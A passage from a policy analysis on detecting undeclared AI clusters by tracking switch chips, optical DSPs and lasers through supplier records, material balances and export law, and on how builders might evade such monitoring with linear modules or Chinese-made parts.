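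A cluster needs so few switch chips that a buyer could hide them more easily than modules, but a verifier could also track them one by one. According to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026), shipments of 1.6-terabit Ethernet ports for AI clusters passed one million in the third quarter. At 64 ports a chip, a million ports need 15,625 chips. Slower switches would add many more, but the total would still be far below the hundreds of millions of lasers that go into modules each year, so a database with the serial number and buyer of every fast switch would be practical. As with modules, industry totals would not be enough to detect a hidden site, because its 120 chips would be under 1 per cent of even those 15,625.

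A larger share of these chips goes to AI clusters than a few years ago. Dell'Oro found that in the second quarter of 2026, spending on switches that connect AI servers to one another overtook spending on switches for the rest of the data centre. Roughly half of the spending therefore still goes to other uses, and a verifier who included every data-centre switch would get many false alarms. Outside China, looking only at switches of 800 gigabits and above would remove most of these false alarms.

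Switch builders need a long time to adopt a new chip. Broadcom took almost nine months to get Tomahawk 6 from samples to volume production. The Next Platform expected switch makers to have products ready in early 2026 and customers to install them in the following quarter. A buyer of finished switches can change supplier much faster. SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, runs on chips from several designers, so the buyer may not have to replace the software that manages the network.

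An undeclared cluster could also use older switch chips. With four planes in both cases, a site with 5,000 AI chips would need about 240 Tomahawk 5 chips instead of 120 Tomahawk 6 chips. Electricity and cabling would cost more, but that would hardly stop a determined buyer, and a verifier who tracked only the newest switch chips would miss the purchase.

Dell'Oro expects shortages to limit the switch market for another one to two years. As with lasers, shortages give customers a reason to use more suppliers, which means more records to collect.

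Inspectors could easily find the switches in a data centre, because each is a separate box or tray with labelled ports. The speeds of the front ports add up to the capacity the switch's chip must have. The chip sits under a heat sink, and the switch's software will usually identify it, though the owner could alter what the software displays. An inspector could open a few switches to confirm which chip they contain. Checking 120 switches would take far less time than checking 20,000 modules.

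### What Broadcom and Nvidia know about buyers

Broadcom's accounts suggest that it often knows a chip's next destination but not its final one. According to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, the company assigns revenue to countries mainly by the delivery location that distributors, equipment makers and contract manufacturers specify. Customers take ownership of most products in Penang, Malaysia, before the products go on to other places.

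Distributors accounted for 48 per cent of Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2025, according to Medici List, a website that summarises company filings. The same summary attributes about 40 per cent of revenue to five end customers. To calculate that figure, Broadcom has to trace sales through its distributors and contract manufacturers to the final buyers, so it must know who the largest ones are. Both percentages cover the whole company, including custom AI chips and software, so the share of switch chips sold through distributors could be much higher or lower than 48 per cent.

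The large customers are again the ones a verifier would already know about. Broadcom's product manager told The Next Platform that cloud companies were pressing the company to deliver Tomahawk 6 as soon as possible, so Broadcom deals with them directly even when another company builds the switches. But a front company that bought 120 finished switches from a reseller would have no reason to contact Broadcom.

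If most of Broadcom's switch chips are handed over in Penang, inspectors there could also check the company's shipping records against the goods. They would learn which switch builders and distributors received each batch, and the verifier could then ask those companies to account for every chip. Broadcom could help by requiring builders to report the serial number and buyer of each switch, as Marvell could for modules. These reports would be easier to compile because there are far fewer switches than modules.

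Nvidia often knows much more. Its Spectrum-X range combines Ethernet switches with network cards and cables, and it also sells NVLink and InfiniBand equipment (Eberly, *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*). When a customer buys the AI chips and the network together, Nvidia can see how large the cluster is meant to be. But some sales go through server makers and resellers. Dell, for example, sells switches with Nvidia's Spectrum-6 chip under its own brand, and would know more than Nvidia about who bought them.

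Nvidia's switch records are best for customers who also buy its AI chips openly, but a verifier who tracks AI chips would find those customers anyway. The records would add most where a customer's switch purchases don't match its AI chip purchases. If a company had bought 1,000 AI chips but enough switches for 5,000, the verifier could ask what the extra switches are for. The company may be planning to expand or using another company's AI chips, but smuggled AI chips would leave the same mismatch.

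### How American export rules treat switch chips

The Next Platform wrote in 2025 that the United States had put export controls on switch chips, as on AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. It did not name the rule, and the comparison with AI chips is probably too strong. The main entry for AI chips in the US Commerce Department's rules, issued in October 2022 and revised a year later, is 3A090, which sets limits based on how much arithmetic a chip can do. A switch chip moves data and does very little arithmetic, so it should fall outside that entry, however large its capacity.

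The 2022 rules also created a broader entry, 3A991.p, for chips that no stricter entry covers and that can move at least 150 gigabytes of data per second in and out. Tomahawk 6 moves 12,800 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it would probably belong there, though Broadcom's announcement of shipments does not give a classification. Finished switches normally come under a telecommunications entry, 5A991, or under the entries for encryption equipment if they encrypt traffic. Sellers generally do not need a licence to send 3A991 or 5A991 goods to an ordinary customer in China. The department may have tightened the entries since 2022.

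An exporter may still need a licence because of the buyer or the intended use. Special restrictions have prevented Huawei from having Taiwan's TSMC make its chips since 2020. The 2022 rules also restrict almost any American goods if the seller knows they are for a Chinese supercomputer. Supercomputers here include any system that can do 200 million billion single-precision calculations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres. Around 3,000 H100s would reach that speed, so a dense site with 5,000 of them could qualify, which would give its owner a reason to hide what the switches are for.

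The Next Platform's own article is more consistent with this reading than with a general ban, because it reports that cloud companies in the United States and China had tested a version of Tomahawk 5 with co-packaged optics.

Because there is no general licence requirement, most Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle switches. Their orders should therefore leave ordinary invoices and shipping records, which helps monitoring. But sellers also do not have to submit a licence application naming the final user for each order. American customs data would not make up for this, because chips can go from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia without entering the United States. A verifier would need Broadcom's own records or the cooperation of the Malaysian government.

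## Collecting suppliers' records and balancing them against known clusters

One supplier's records rarely reveal a hidden cluster. If Broadcom reported 120 switch chips going to a distributor in Malaysia and a module maker reported 20,000 modules going to a reseller in Singapore, neither sale would look unusual. To find the cluster, a verifier has to connect such sales with each other and with the clusters owners have declared. Scher and colleagues propose finding AI chips this way, and the procedure here adapts their plan to network parts.

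### From a list of parts to a list of gaps

1. List the parts to monitor, and decide how much a buyer can purchase before anyone follows it up.
2. Require the makers of those parts to report what they sold, to whom and where they delivered it.
3. Compare chip designers' sales with their foundries' output.
4. Follow the parts to module makers and switch builders, and compare what these firms received with what they built.
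5. Compare the finished modules and switches with what declared clusters contain.
6. Investigate anything that does not match.

The list should cover DSPs, EMLs, CW lasers and switch chips, including older models, because a hidden Chinese cluster might well run on 100- and 400-gigabit modules. Makers should report every sale, since a buyer could split a big order into small ones. The threshold for following up a buyer can then apply to its total purchases over a year. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, clusters with less computing power than 1,000 H100s have to move into shared, monitored facilities. A cluster of 1,000 AI chips with 800-gigabit links needs about 4,000 modules and two dozen switch chips, so a threshold of 1,000 modules or six switch chips would leave a reasonable margin. If 63 million fast modules ship in a year, no more than 63,000 buyers can reach the module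 threshold. The real number would be far smaller, because each cloud company buys so many.

A useful sales record includes the part number, quantity, date, buyer and delivery address, along with serial numbers for switch chips and batch numbers for DSPs and lasers. Buyers should report their purchases too, so that each sale appears in two companies' records and a mistake by either one shows up as a discrepancy. Many discrepancies will only be due to timing, such as when a shipment leaves on 30 June and arrives on 4 July.

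Matching designers' records with foundries' records is harder because, as with lasers, it requires converting wafer counts into chip counts. If a DSP measures 50 square millimetres, which is a guess, a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 1,300 of them. A designer that sells 5 million DSPs a year at a 90 per cent yield then needs about 4,300 wafers. An error of one percentage point in the yield changes the expected output by about 55,000 DSPs, enough for nearly three hidden sites with 5,000 AI chips each. The companies that test finished chips would be better sources because their machines can log every chip that passes.

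Foundry records allow an extra check on switch chips. The Next Platform reports that Tomahawk 6 combines a central packet-processing chiplet with separate SerDes chiplets, four in the 512-lane version. If a foundry had made 10,000 central chiplets for that version, Broadcom could have sold at most 10,000 finished chips, and the foundry should also have made about 40,000 SerDes chiplets.

At the other end of the chain, the verifier compares deliveries with declared clusters. Suppose suppliers report delivering 600,000 modules to a cluster that needs 524,000. Spares might account for 10,000 of the extra modules, but the remaining 66,000 could connect another 16,500 AI chips elsewhere. If inspectors instead find more modules in a cluster than suppliers reported delivering, the records are missing at least one supplier, which may have other customers.

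An investigation would normally start with one government questioning another. Under the draft agreement, the questioned government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself, after which the other government can request a challenge inspection. Five days is probably too short to trace a batch of modules through three resellers, so questions about supply records may need a longer deadline. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would be harsh on small resellers, some of which will simply have kept poor records.

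### The material balance

A *material balance* is an account of everything that entered and left a company over a certain period. Nuclear inspectors use it for uranium and plutonium. For the DSPs at a module maker, the formula is:

unexplained DSPs = opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded scrap − closing stock

Shipments here are the DSPs that left inside finished modules. An invented example for one quarter might look like this:

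| Item | DSPs |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 |
| Receipts | + 1,000,000 |
| Shipments | − 930,000 |
| Recorded scrap | − 12,000 |
| Closing stock | − 240,000 |
| Unexplained | 18,000 |

The maker's records leave 18,000 DSPs unaccounted for, almost enough for a hidden site with 5,000 AI chips. If inspectors find 11,000 of them in half-built modules on the production line, and trace another 4,000 to free replacements for faulty modules, which the maker did not record as sales, 3,000 remain unaccounted for.

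Whether a gap of 3,000 is suspicious depends on how accurately the maker can count. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 2,000 in each stock count and 3,000 in the scrap figure, and the other figures are exact. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the balance is √(2,000² + 2,000² + 3,000²), or about 4,100. A verifier willing to investigate an honest maker one time in twenty should look into gaps above about 6,800 (1.645 × 4,100). A real loss would have to reach about 13,600 to have a 95 per cent chance of producing a gap above that threshold.

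A single quarterly check would miss a loss of 5,000 DSPs about two times in three. If the same loss recurred every quarter, it would total 20,000 over a year, and an annual balance would catch it about nine times in ten. The annual balance does better because each quarter's closing stock is the next quarter's opening stock, so errors in the stock counts between quarters cancel out.

If a maker records a sale to a front company, the account still balances, because the modules did leave the factory. Only a comparison with declared clusters can reveal the sale.

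The first balance is the hardest because nobody knows the opening stock. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart propose locating them at one moment, for example through owners' reports and inspections, and tracking them from then on. For modules, the opening stock would be very large. LEDinside's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* reports TrendForce's estimate that 24 million modules of 800 gigabits or more would ship in 2025. If records began in 2027, those modules and the 63 million from 2026, about 87 million in all, would already be in data centres, warehouses and scrapyards. A count that missed 0.1 per cent of them would leave out enough modules for about 22,000 AI chips.

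### The parts in a cluster of 131,072 AI chips

To tell whether a set of purchases fits a declared cluster, a verifier has to calculate what the cluster needs. In the simplest case, the network has two tiers of switch chips with k ports each. Each lower-tier chip uses half its ports to connect to AI chips, through their network cards, and the other half to link once to every upper-tier chip, so the upper tier has k/2 chips. Each upper-tier chip uses one port for every lower-tier chip, so the lower tier has k chips. The network therefore has 3k/2 switch chips and connects k × k/2, or k²/2, AI chips.

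For Tomahawk 6, which has 512 ports of 200 gigabits, the formula gives a network of 131,072 AI chips, the same size as the one The Next Platform describes. Giving each AI chip 800 gigabits takes four planes, which need 3,072 switch chips in total. If every link is optical and there are four 800-gigabit modules for each AI chip, the cluster needs 524,288 modules and the same number of DSPs. At eight EMLs a module, it also needs 4.2 million EMLs, about 8 per cent of the 50.7 million lasers that TrendForce expects factories to be able to make each month.

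These totals assume that every port is in use, that the owner has not cut links between tiers to save money, and that there are no spares. They exclude the separate networks for storage and for links to other sites. Each 800-gigabit module has to serve four 200-gigabit links that may lead to different places, which is possible when each lane has its own fibre. Eight EMLs per module means that each lane carries 100 gigabits, as in the 1,024-lane version of Tomahawk 6.

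| Design | Modules (and DSPs) | Lasers | Share of one month's laser capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links optical, 800-gigabit modules, eight EMLs each | 524,288 | 4.2 million | 8.3% |
| The same, with copper between servers and the lower tier | 262,144 | 2.1 million | 4.1% |
| All optical, 200-gigabit lanes, four EMLs in each 800-gigabit module | 524,288 | 2.1 million | 4.1% |
| All optical, 200-gigabit lanes, 1.6-terabit modules in the switches | 327,680 | 2.1 million | 4.1% |
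| All optical, 800-gigabit modules, two CW lasers each | 524,288 | 1.0 million | 2.1% |
| All optical, three tiers of Tomahawk 5 chips, eight EMLs a module | 786,432 | 6.3 million | 12.4% |

Copper is a realistic option for at least some of the links to the lower tier. Each switch chip in that tier serves 256 AI chips, which fill about four racks at 72 to a rack. The Next Platform reports that Tomahawk 5 can drive powered copper cables up to four metres long. Some servers would probably be too far away for these cables, so copper would replace fewer than half of the modules.

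Combining copper with 1.6-terabit modules in the switches would cut the total to 131,072 modules, or one per AI chip. With Tomahawk 5 chips and no copper, the cluster would need six per AI chip. The Next Platform puts the increase in transceivers above the lowest tier at 1.7 times, a little less than the doubling assumed here. If a verifier knew only that someone had bought 524,288 modules, the buyer could therefore have anywhere from 87,000 to 524,000 AI chips. Knowing the modules' speed and the switch chips' model would narrow that range considerably.

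Real designs can differ even more. According to LEDinside, TrendForce expects nearly 4 million of Google's AI chips (TPUs) to ship in 2026 and to need more than 6 million fast modules, or about 1.5 each. At that rate, 131,072 AI chips would need about 197,000 modules. Google uses copper for short links and connects racks through switches that redirect light without converting it to electrical signals, so those switches don't contain switch chips like Broadcom's. Owners should therefore have to declare how they connected each cluster as well as how many AI chips it has.

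### What a 1 per cent error could hide

One per cent of 63 million fast modules is 630,000. At four modules each, they could connect about 157,000 AI chips, more than the whole cluster in the example. The 63 million is a forecast that TrendForce published in December 2025. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* gives TrendForce's later forecast that more than 92 million transceivers of all speeds would ship in 2026. The two forecasts are consistent, and together they imply that fast modules would make up about two thirds of the total. But both are forecasts rather than counts of what factories shipped, and the true numbers could easily be several per cent higher or lower.

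Even if the records were perfect and nobody hid anything, large gaps would appear in the world totals. Growth alone could produce one. Suppose a module maker ships each finished module two months after receiving its DSP. When yearly output rises from 24 million to 63 million modules, the number of DSPs in that two-month pipeline rises by about 6.5 million. Designers would have sold that many more DSPs than module makers had shipped, a gap of 10 per cent.

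Stocks of finished modules cause a similar problem. The industry ships 63 million fast modules a year, or about 1.2 million a week. If nervous buyers kept nine weeks' supply instead of eight, the extra week's stock would be about twice the 1 per cent gap. Buyers are more likely to hoard modules during a shortage.

Module makers also scrap some of their DSPs. At a guessed rate of 3 per cent, they would lose about 1.9 million a year. Some rejected modules go back for repair, so the same DSP can enter the records twice. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken AI chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Governments could do the same with scrapped DSPs, and could pay little for them because they have little value.

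Data-centre owners keep spare modules to replace those that fail. A 2 per cent stock of spares for the example cluster would be about 10,500 modules, enough to connect 2,600 AI chips elsewhere. Inspectors could count the remaining spares and ask to see the failed modules.

A verifier should draw up a separate balance for each company and use world totals only as a rough check. Switch chips are the best candidates for a balance that covers more than one company. The 1.6-terabit Ethernet ports that shipped for AI clusters in the third quarter of 2026 needed about 15,600 of the newest switch chips, and 1 per cent of those could connect about 6,700 AI chips. A hidden cluster of that size would still be sizeable, but there are so few switch chips that a verifier could ask about each missing serial number.

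### Who could demand the records

The United States has jurisdiction over the most important suppliers and already has some of the necessary powers. Its export rules require exporters to keep records for five years and produce them on request. The Defense Production Act, parts of which Congress must periodically renew, has allowed the Commerce Department to send companies mandatory surveys about their supply chains, including their domestic sales.

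Export licences can require more of sellers. Since January, sellers of Nvidia's H200 chips to China have had to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can enforce these conditions well inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real owner. Most switch chips and optical parts probably don't need a licence for ordinary customers, so their sellers would not face such conditions.

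The nearest model for a permanent register is the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips. The original version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The department could demand this information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let it demand the information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips. Under a similar law for network parts, the department could trace a switch chip from Broadcom through a distributor to a switch builder, even if none of them needed a licence.

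The 2025 version of the bill covers the export entries for AI chips and for computers that contain them, so Congress would have to add switch chips, DSPs and lasers in a new law. The House version also rules out applying its requirements to chips inside the United States. That is reasonable in a law against smuggling, but an international agreement would have to cover American clusters too.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed all three. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, had called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But a congressman who co-sponsored the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately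 told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Collecting sales records needs no new technology, so objections to a register of network parts would probably concern cost and secrecy rather than technical feasibility.

Delay could be a bigger problem. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days to impose its main requirements, and the House version gives it a year. At the current rate, module makers would ship about 63 million more fast modules in that time. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal experience, criticises these deadlines and objects that inspections are optional and merely "periodic". Rehman argues that they should be random or come at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do. This point also holds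 for stock counts, because a company that knew the date could move DSPs between warehouses before the inspectors arrived.

Japan and Taiwan would have to collect records from most of the remaining laser makers and the main foundry. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government demand reports from exporters and inspect their premises, and Taiwan requires exporters of listed high-tech goods to keep records. These powers mainly serve export control, so it is unclear whether they would apply to domestic sales. Malaysia and Thailand would matter too, because Broadcom hands over most of its products in Malaysia and the biggest Chinese module makers have factories in Thailand.

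### Broadcom's place in the account

Broadcom is the only company that is a leading supplier of DSPs, lasers and switch chips. A single demand from the American government could therefore produce records on all three, and the records would be more useful together. If a module maker bought 1 million DSPs and 8 million EMLs from Broadcom, its modules probably use eight EMLs each. If it bought 1 million DSPs and 2 million CW lasers, it is probably making silicon photonics modules with two lasers each. The verifier could then estimate more confidently how many modules other laser sales to that maker represent. This works only for makers that buy similar shares of their DSPs and lasers from Broadcom, and many will mix suppliers, especially during a shortage.

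Broadcom's three sets of records are not independent, which is a drawback of relying on them. If its managers misreported sales to one customer, they could adjust the figures for DSPs, lasers and switch chips together so that they still matched. Matching records are stronger evidence when they come from separate companies, so the verifier should compare Broadcom's chip sales with its foundry's output and its customers' receipts. The verifier should do the same for Marvell if it completes its purchase of Lumentum.

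### Why China would trust the records

Most of the records on DSPs, lasers and switch chips would come from companies regulated by the United States, Japan or Taiwan, so China has little reason to accept them on trust. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction when American lawmakers moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill. China would probably see a register of Chinese buyers as preparation for more controls. The House version of the Chip Security Act would do little to ease that suspicion, because it also requires yearly reports on how China's missile forces use AI.

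Tang and Tran warn that extra monitoring conditions raise counterintelligence concerns and give a country more reason to rely on its own computing hardware. Monitoring DSPs and switch chips could have the same effect. If Chinese firms expected every purchase from Broadcom to be recorded in an American database, they would have another reason to buy from Huawei, and the database would gradually miss more of the clusters it was meant to find.

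American allies might hesitate too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent US chip export policy as inconsistent and argues that separate national regimes leave gaps that smugglers can use. A joint register run by several governments would be harder to set up than an American one, but less likely to be scrapped after an election.

China would also want to know who checks American clusters. Module makers' records could support much of that checking. Innolight and Eoptolink sell most of their fast modules abroad, so their records bear directly on American clusters, and the Chinese government could demand them without asking Washington. The records have gaps because some modules reach data centres under other brands, but these companies are still much closer to data centres in the supply chain than Marvell is.

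The United States and China could each give the other sales records it lacks, with the United States disclosing sales of DSPs, lasers and switch chips and China disclosing sales of finished modules. When Marvell sells DSPs to Innolight, Marvell's record of the sale is under American authority and Innolight's is under Chinese authority. If either government altered its copy, the other would see that the two didn't match. This seems to be the best argument for monitoring both module makers and their suppliers, even if monitoring only one would be cheaper.

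The exchange would not cover everything. An American company could put a Broadcom DSP in a module and sell it to an American data centre, and no Chinese firm would have a record of it. Huawei could do the same inside China. Trade restrictions widen these gaps. If the United States banned Chinese modules, China would lose its best source of information about American clusters.

Inspections in both countries would have to fill these gaps. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to insist on verification based on its own analysis, and their draft supports those separate efforts. For network parts, that could mean Chinese inspectors count the switches in an American data centre and American inspectors do the same in China. The American government would need new legal powers to admit Chinese inspectors to private buildings, and owners would object.

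### Sealed and aggregated reports

Companies would have good reasons to object even to sharing records with a neutral body. Customer lists and prices help competitors, and advance knowledge of a large order could move share prices. A delivery address could also reveal a military data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever holds it.

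*Aggregated reports* would reveal the least. Each maker could publish its monthly sales of each part by country, without naming buyers. A verifier could use these totals to estimate how much network capacity a country was adding, but they would be far too coarse to reveal a site with 5,000 AI chips.

*Sealed reports* would keep the details available without revealing them immediately. Each company would encrypt its full records and deposit them with a neutral body, along with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing the records later would change the fingerprint, so the company could not secretly rewrite them once an investigation began. The verifier would open only a random sample unless something looked wrong, much as Scher and colleagues suggest for AI chips.

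The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices for the year and 20 of them are for deliveries to an undeclared site. A random sample of 300 invoices has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20, while a sample of 1,500 has a 96 per cent chance. The inspectors would also have to recognise that something is wrong with the invoice, which would mean checking each delivery address in the sample against the list of declared sites and probably visiting a few.

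Companies could also let a verifier match their records without reading them. A seller and a buyer would agree on a secret key, use it to turn each serial number into a scrambled code, and send the verifier only the codes. A code that appeared on only one list would represent a part that had gone missing between the seller and the buyer. If the codes were made without a key, anyone could scramble every possible serial number and compare the results with the list, because serial numbers often follow simple patterns. This method suits switch chips and modules better than lasers, which nobody can identify individually.

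Whoever opened the sealed records would still learn secrets. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Scher and colleagues point out that the agency still publishes detailed reports on its field. A rule for staff would not stop a government from misusing the records, however. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Opening the records could require similar approval, with the decryption key split between American, Chinese and third-country officials. But if the United States or China could block the opening of its own companies' records, joint approval would protect violators as well as trade secrets. The random samples should therefore open automatically, and only a company's full customer list should require joint approval.

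## Evasion by building with parts that are not monitored

A material balance covers only parts whose makers report their sales. A builder who bought from other makers, or designed a network that needed fewer of the monitored parts, would leave no gap in the accounts. How hard this is depends on the part. DSPs are the easiest to do without, because modules that lack them are already on sale and use less electricity. To avoid the fastest switch chips, a builder would need either several slower ones or AI chips designed to connect directly to each other.

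### Modules without a DSP

In an ordinary link, the DSP at each end of the fibre recovers the signal and sends on a clean copy, so little noise carries over from one stretch to the next. A linear-drive module has no DSP and only amplifies and converts the signal, so noise builds up all the way from one switch chip to the other. Ramachandra and Rezaie (2026) explain in *Linear Pluggable Optics* that the switch chip, the laser driver and the receiving amplifier have to do the DSP's work between them. Linear-drive links make more errors and don't reach as far. They also need more complex SerDes circuits in the switch chip, which makes 200-gigabit lanes difficult.

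In return, the builder saves electricity. DataCenterNews reports that an ordinary 1.6-terabit module uses 23 to 25 watts. Semtech, which sells chips for linear modules, targets about 10 watts without the DSP. For 800-gigabit modules, *Linear Pluggable Optics* (Lin, 2026) puts the saving at 40 to 50 per cent. Figures from the Chinese module maker Gigalight (2026) imply that an ordinary 800-gigabit module uses about 15 watts. Cutting that by 40 per cent across the 20,000 modules of a 5,000-chip site would save 120 kilowatts, or 2 per cent of the site's power.

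Linear modules are an ordinary product at 100 gigabits per lane. Ramachandra and Rezaie report that Eoptolink offers 400- and 800-gigabit versions in high volume. Their evidence for modules at 200 gigabits per lane comes mostly from trade-show demonstrations. At one show in 2025, every company that showed a 1.6-terabit linear module also showed a half-linear version. Because the half-linear version keeps a DSP for outgoing signals, it would still appear in a DSP designer's records.

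Linear drive has spread much more slowly than its supporters hoped. In 2023 Patel described an industry-wide push to design out Marvell's DSPs, but most modules still have a DSP, and Cignal AI expects linear modules to keep only a small share of the market. That small share doesn't help a verifier much, because 20,000 modules are a tiny order even in a small market. The usual objections to linear drive also matter less for a hidden site. Cloud companies want modules and switches from many makers to work together, while a secretive builder could buy one model of each and tune the links by hand. The links would also be short if the whole site were in one building.

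However, linear modules make other monitored parts more important. Cisco pairs its linear modules with a switch chip that has extra signal conditioning, and the Juniper and Arista switches that Ramachandra and Rezaie mention use Broadcom chips. A builder who wanted to avoid both American DSPs and American switch chips would need a Chinese switch chip with very good SerDes circuits. The drivers and amplifiers are also specialised, and the companies promoting or selling them include four American firms, Macom, Semtech, MaxLinear and Marvell. A verifier could add these chips to the list of monitored parts and ask module makers to report linear modules separately.

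Some modules keep a DSP but use a smaller one. Gigalight advertises an 800-gigabit module with four DSP lanes instead of eight. Anyone who assumed a four-lane DSP meant a 400-gigabit module would underestimate the network's bandwidth by half.

Slower modules are a poor way to avoid DSPs. Modules with 50- or 100-gigabit lanes still use PAM4 and normally contain a DSP. Two signal levels suffice only at 25 gigabits per lane, as in older 100-gigabit modules, which can use a much simpler chip instead. Many of these older modules also replace the EML or CW laser with a simpler type that a verifier may not be tracking. But matching 800 gigabits per AI chip would take at least 160,000 of them. At a typical 3.5 watts each, they would draw 560 kilowatts, about 9 per cent of the site's power. The site would also need many more switch chips, because each would have to run its lanes at a fraction of full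 speed.

### Chinese DSP designers

The best public evidence on Chinese DSPs comes from 裕太微 (2026), a Chinese designer of network chips that wants to compete with them. When it had to justify a share sale to the Shanghai stock exchange, it listed the main companies selling chips that run at about 100 gigabits per lane. Jiyiwei (集益威) was the only Chinese company on the list.

Jiyiwei earned 2.3 million yuan (about $320,000) from optical DSPs in 2025. If a DSP costs $150, the guess used earlier, that is about 2,100 DSPs, a tenth of what a 5,000-chip site needs. Sales that small look more like samples and trial orders than volume supply. But Jiyiwei earned over 70 times as much from *retimers*, chips that receive a weakened electrical signal and send out a fresh copy. Retimers use much of the same circuitry as DSPs, so Jiyiwei has already solved some of the hard problems in designing a DSP and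 could expand quickly if a module maker approved its DSP.

裕太微 has a reason to play down its Chinese rivals because it is asking investors to fund a new entrant. It compiled the list from annual reports, company websites and similar documents, which would tend to omit chips that a company makes only for its own use. Huawei is not on the list, but it already designs coherent DSPs and could very probably design one for shorter links. At least three other Chinese firms have developed or are developing circuits for 100-gigabit lanes.

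A complete newcomer would take years to develop a DSP. 裕太微's own technology reaches 10 gigabits per lane, and the company expects its 100-gigabit-per-lane project to take about four years. Nothing on the list suggests that a Chinese DSP for 200-gigabit lanes is in volume production.

Whether a Chinese DSP escapes monitoring also depends on which foundry makes it. Jiyiwei does not appear to have disclosed its foundry. If TSMC makes the chips, Taiwan's government could ask for the order records, and the verifier would learn how many DSPs exist even if Jiyiwei refused to cooperate. If a foundry in China makes them, only the Chinese government could demand those records. Marvell's early DSPs for 100-gigabit lanes used a 7-nanometre process, and the Chinese foundry SMIC already makes chips for Huawei on a roughly comparable process. Making 100-gigabit-per-lane DSPs in China therefore looks feasible,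 though it would probably cost more and produce more faulty chips.

### Chinese lasers

China is much further along in making lasers than DSPs. Yuanjie, a laser maker from Shaanxi, sold 17.7 million lasers for data centres in 2025, up from 2.3 million the year before. Most of the growth came from CW lasers. A 5,000-chip site that used silicon photonics modules with two lasers each would need 40,000 lasers, fewer than Yuanjie sold in an average day that year.

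A powerful enough CW laser can serve either 100- or 200-gigabit lanes, because the silicon chip does the modulating. EMLs are harder, because their modulators have to run at the full speed of the lane. Yuanjie has 100-gigabit EMLs on sale and has developed 200-gigabit ones, but it still calls bringing both to market a near-term goal.

Reports about other Chinese makers are harder to interpret. SMM's *San'an Optoelectronics* (2025) reports that San'an was shipping "400G optical chips" in volume and making 800G ones on a small scale. Those numbers usually refer to the speed of the whole module, so the chips could run at 50, 100 or 200 gigabits per lane. They could also be photodetectors instead of lasers. SMM's *Multiple Domestic High-Speed Optical Communication Chips Enter Mass Production* (2026) describes several Chinese chips as gradually entering mass production over the previous year.

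Laboratory results are even weaker evidence. *Advanced Fabrication of 56 Gbaud Electro-Absorption Modulated Laser (EML) Chips* (Xu, 2025) describes a 100-gigabit EML that passed 500 hours of ageing tests. Commercial makers test for far longer and have to show that chips from many wafers all last.

| Maker | 100 gigabits per lane | 200 gigabits per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanjie, CW lasers | Volume supply | The same lasers can be used |
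| Yuanjie, EMLs | On sale, volume unclear | Developed, not yet in volume |
| San'an | Possibly in volume, type of chip unclear | Unclear |
| Accelink and HG Genuine | Volume unclear | Volume unclear |

Accelink and HG Genuine are better known as module makers than as laser makers. Reliable figures for their output of fast lasers are hard to find, so a verifier should not assume either that they can make enough for their own modules or that they can't.

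A builder could partly make up for unreliable lasers by keeping spares. Suppose cheaper lasers raised the share of modules that fail each year from 1 to 5 per cent. The 5,000-chip site would then lose 1,000 modules a year instead of 200, or nearly three a day. Replacing them would cost little, but each failure could interrupt a training run.

Silicon photonics modules also need a photonic chip, and foundries outside China, such as Tower, make many of these. A Chinese builder with plenty of CW lasers might still depend on a foreign foundry for the chip that modulates their light. Photonic chips could therefore be worth monitoring too, although their features are large enough that Chinese companies could probably learn to make them in older factories.

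### Chinese switch chips

Centec (盛科通信) is the main Chinese company that sells data-centre switch chips to other firms. Its annual results list a top capacity of 25.6 terabits per second, with ports of up to 800 gigabits per second (盛科通信, 2026). That is a quarter of the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, and Broadcom reached 25.6 terabits per second in 2019.

If a builder can divide Centec's chip into 128 ports of 200 gigabits, two tiers of switches are still enough for 5,000 AI chips. Four planes would need about 470 of Centec's chips, compared with about 120 Tomahawk 6 chips. Even if each of the 350 extra switches drew a kilowatt, the site's power use would rise by only about 6 per cent. The bigger burdens would be the extra cabling and the work of getting a less widely used chip to run a large training network smoothly. If the chip offers fewer ports, the builder would need a third tier,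 with more switches and modules.

Centec leaves manufacturing to outside foundries, and it is unclear whether its fastest chips come from China or Taiwan. Centec has also begun letting other companies order its chips from suppliers and sell them in return for a royalty. Those chips would not appear in Centec's own sales records, so a verifier would also need the licensees' records.

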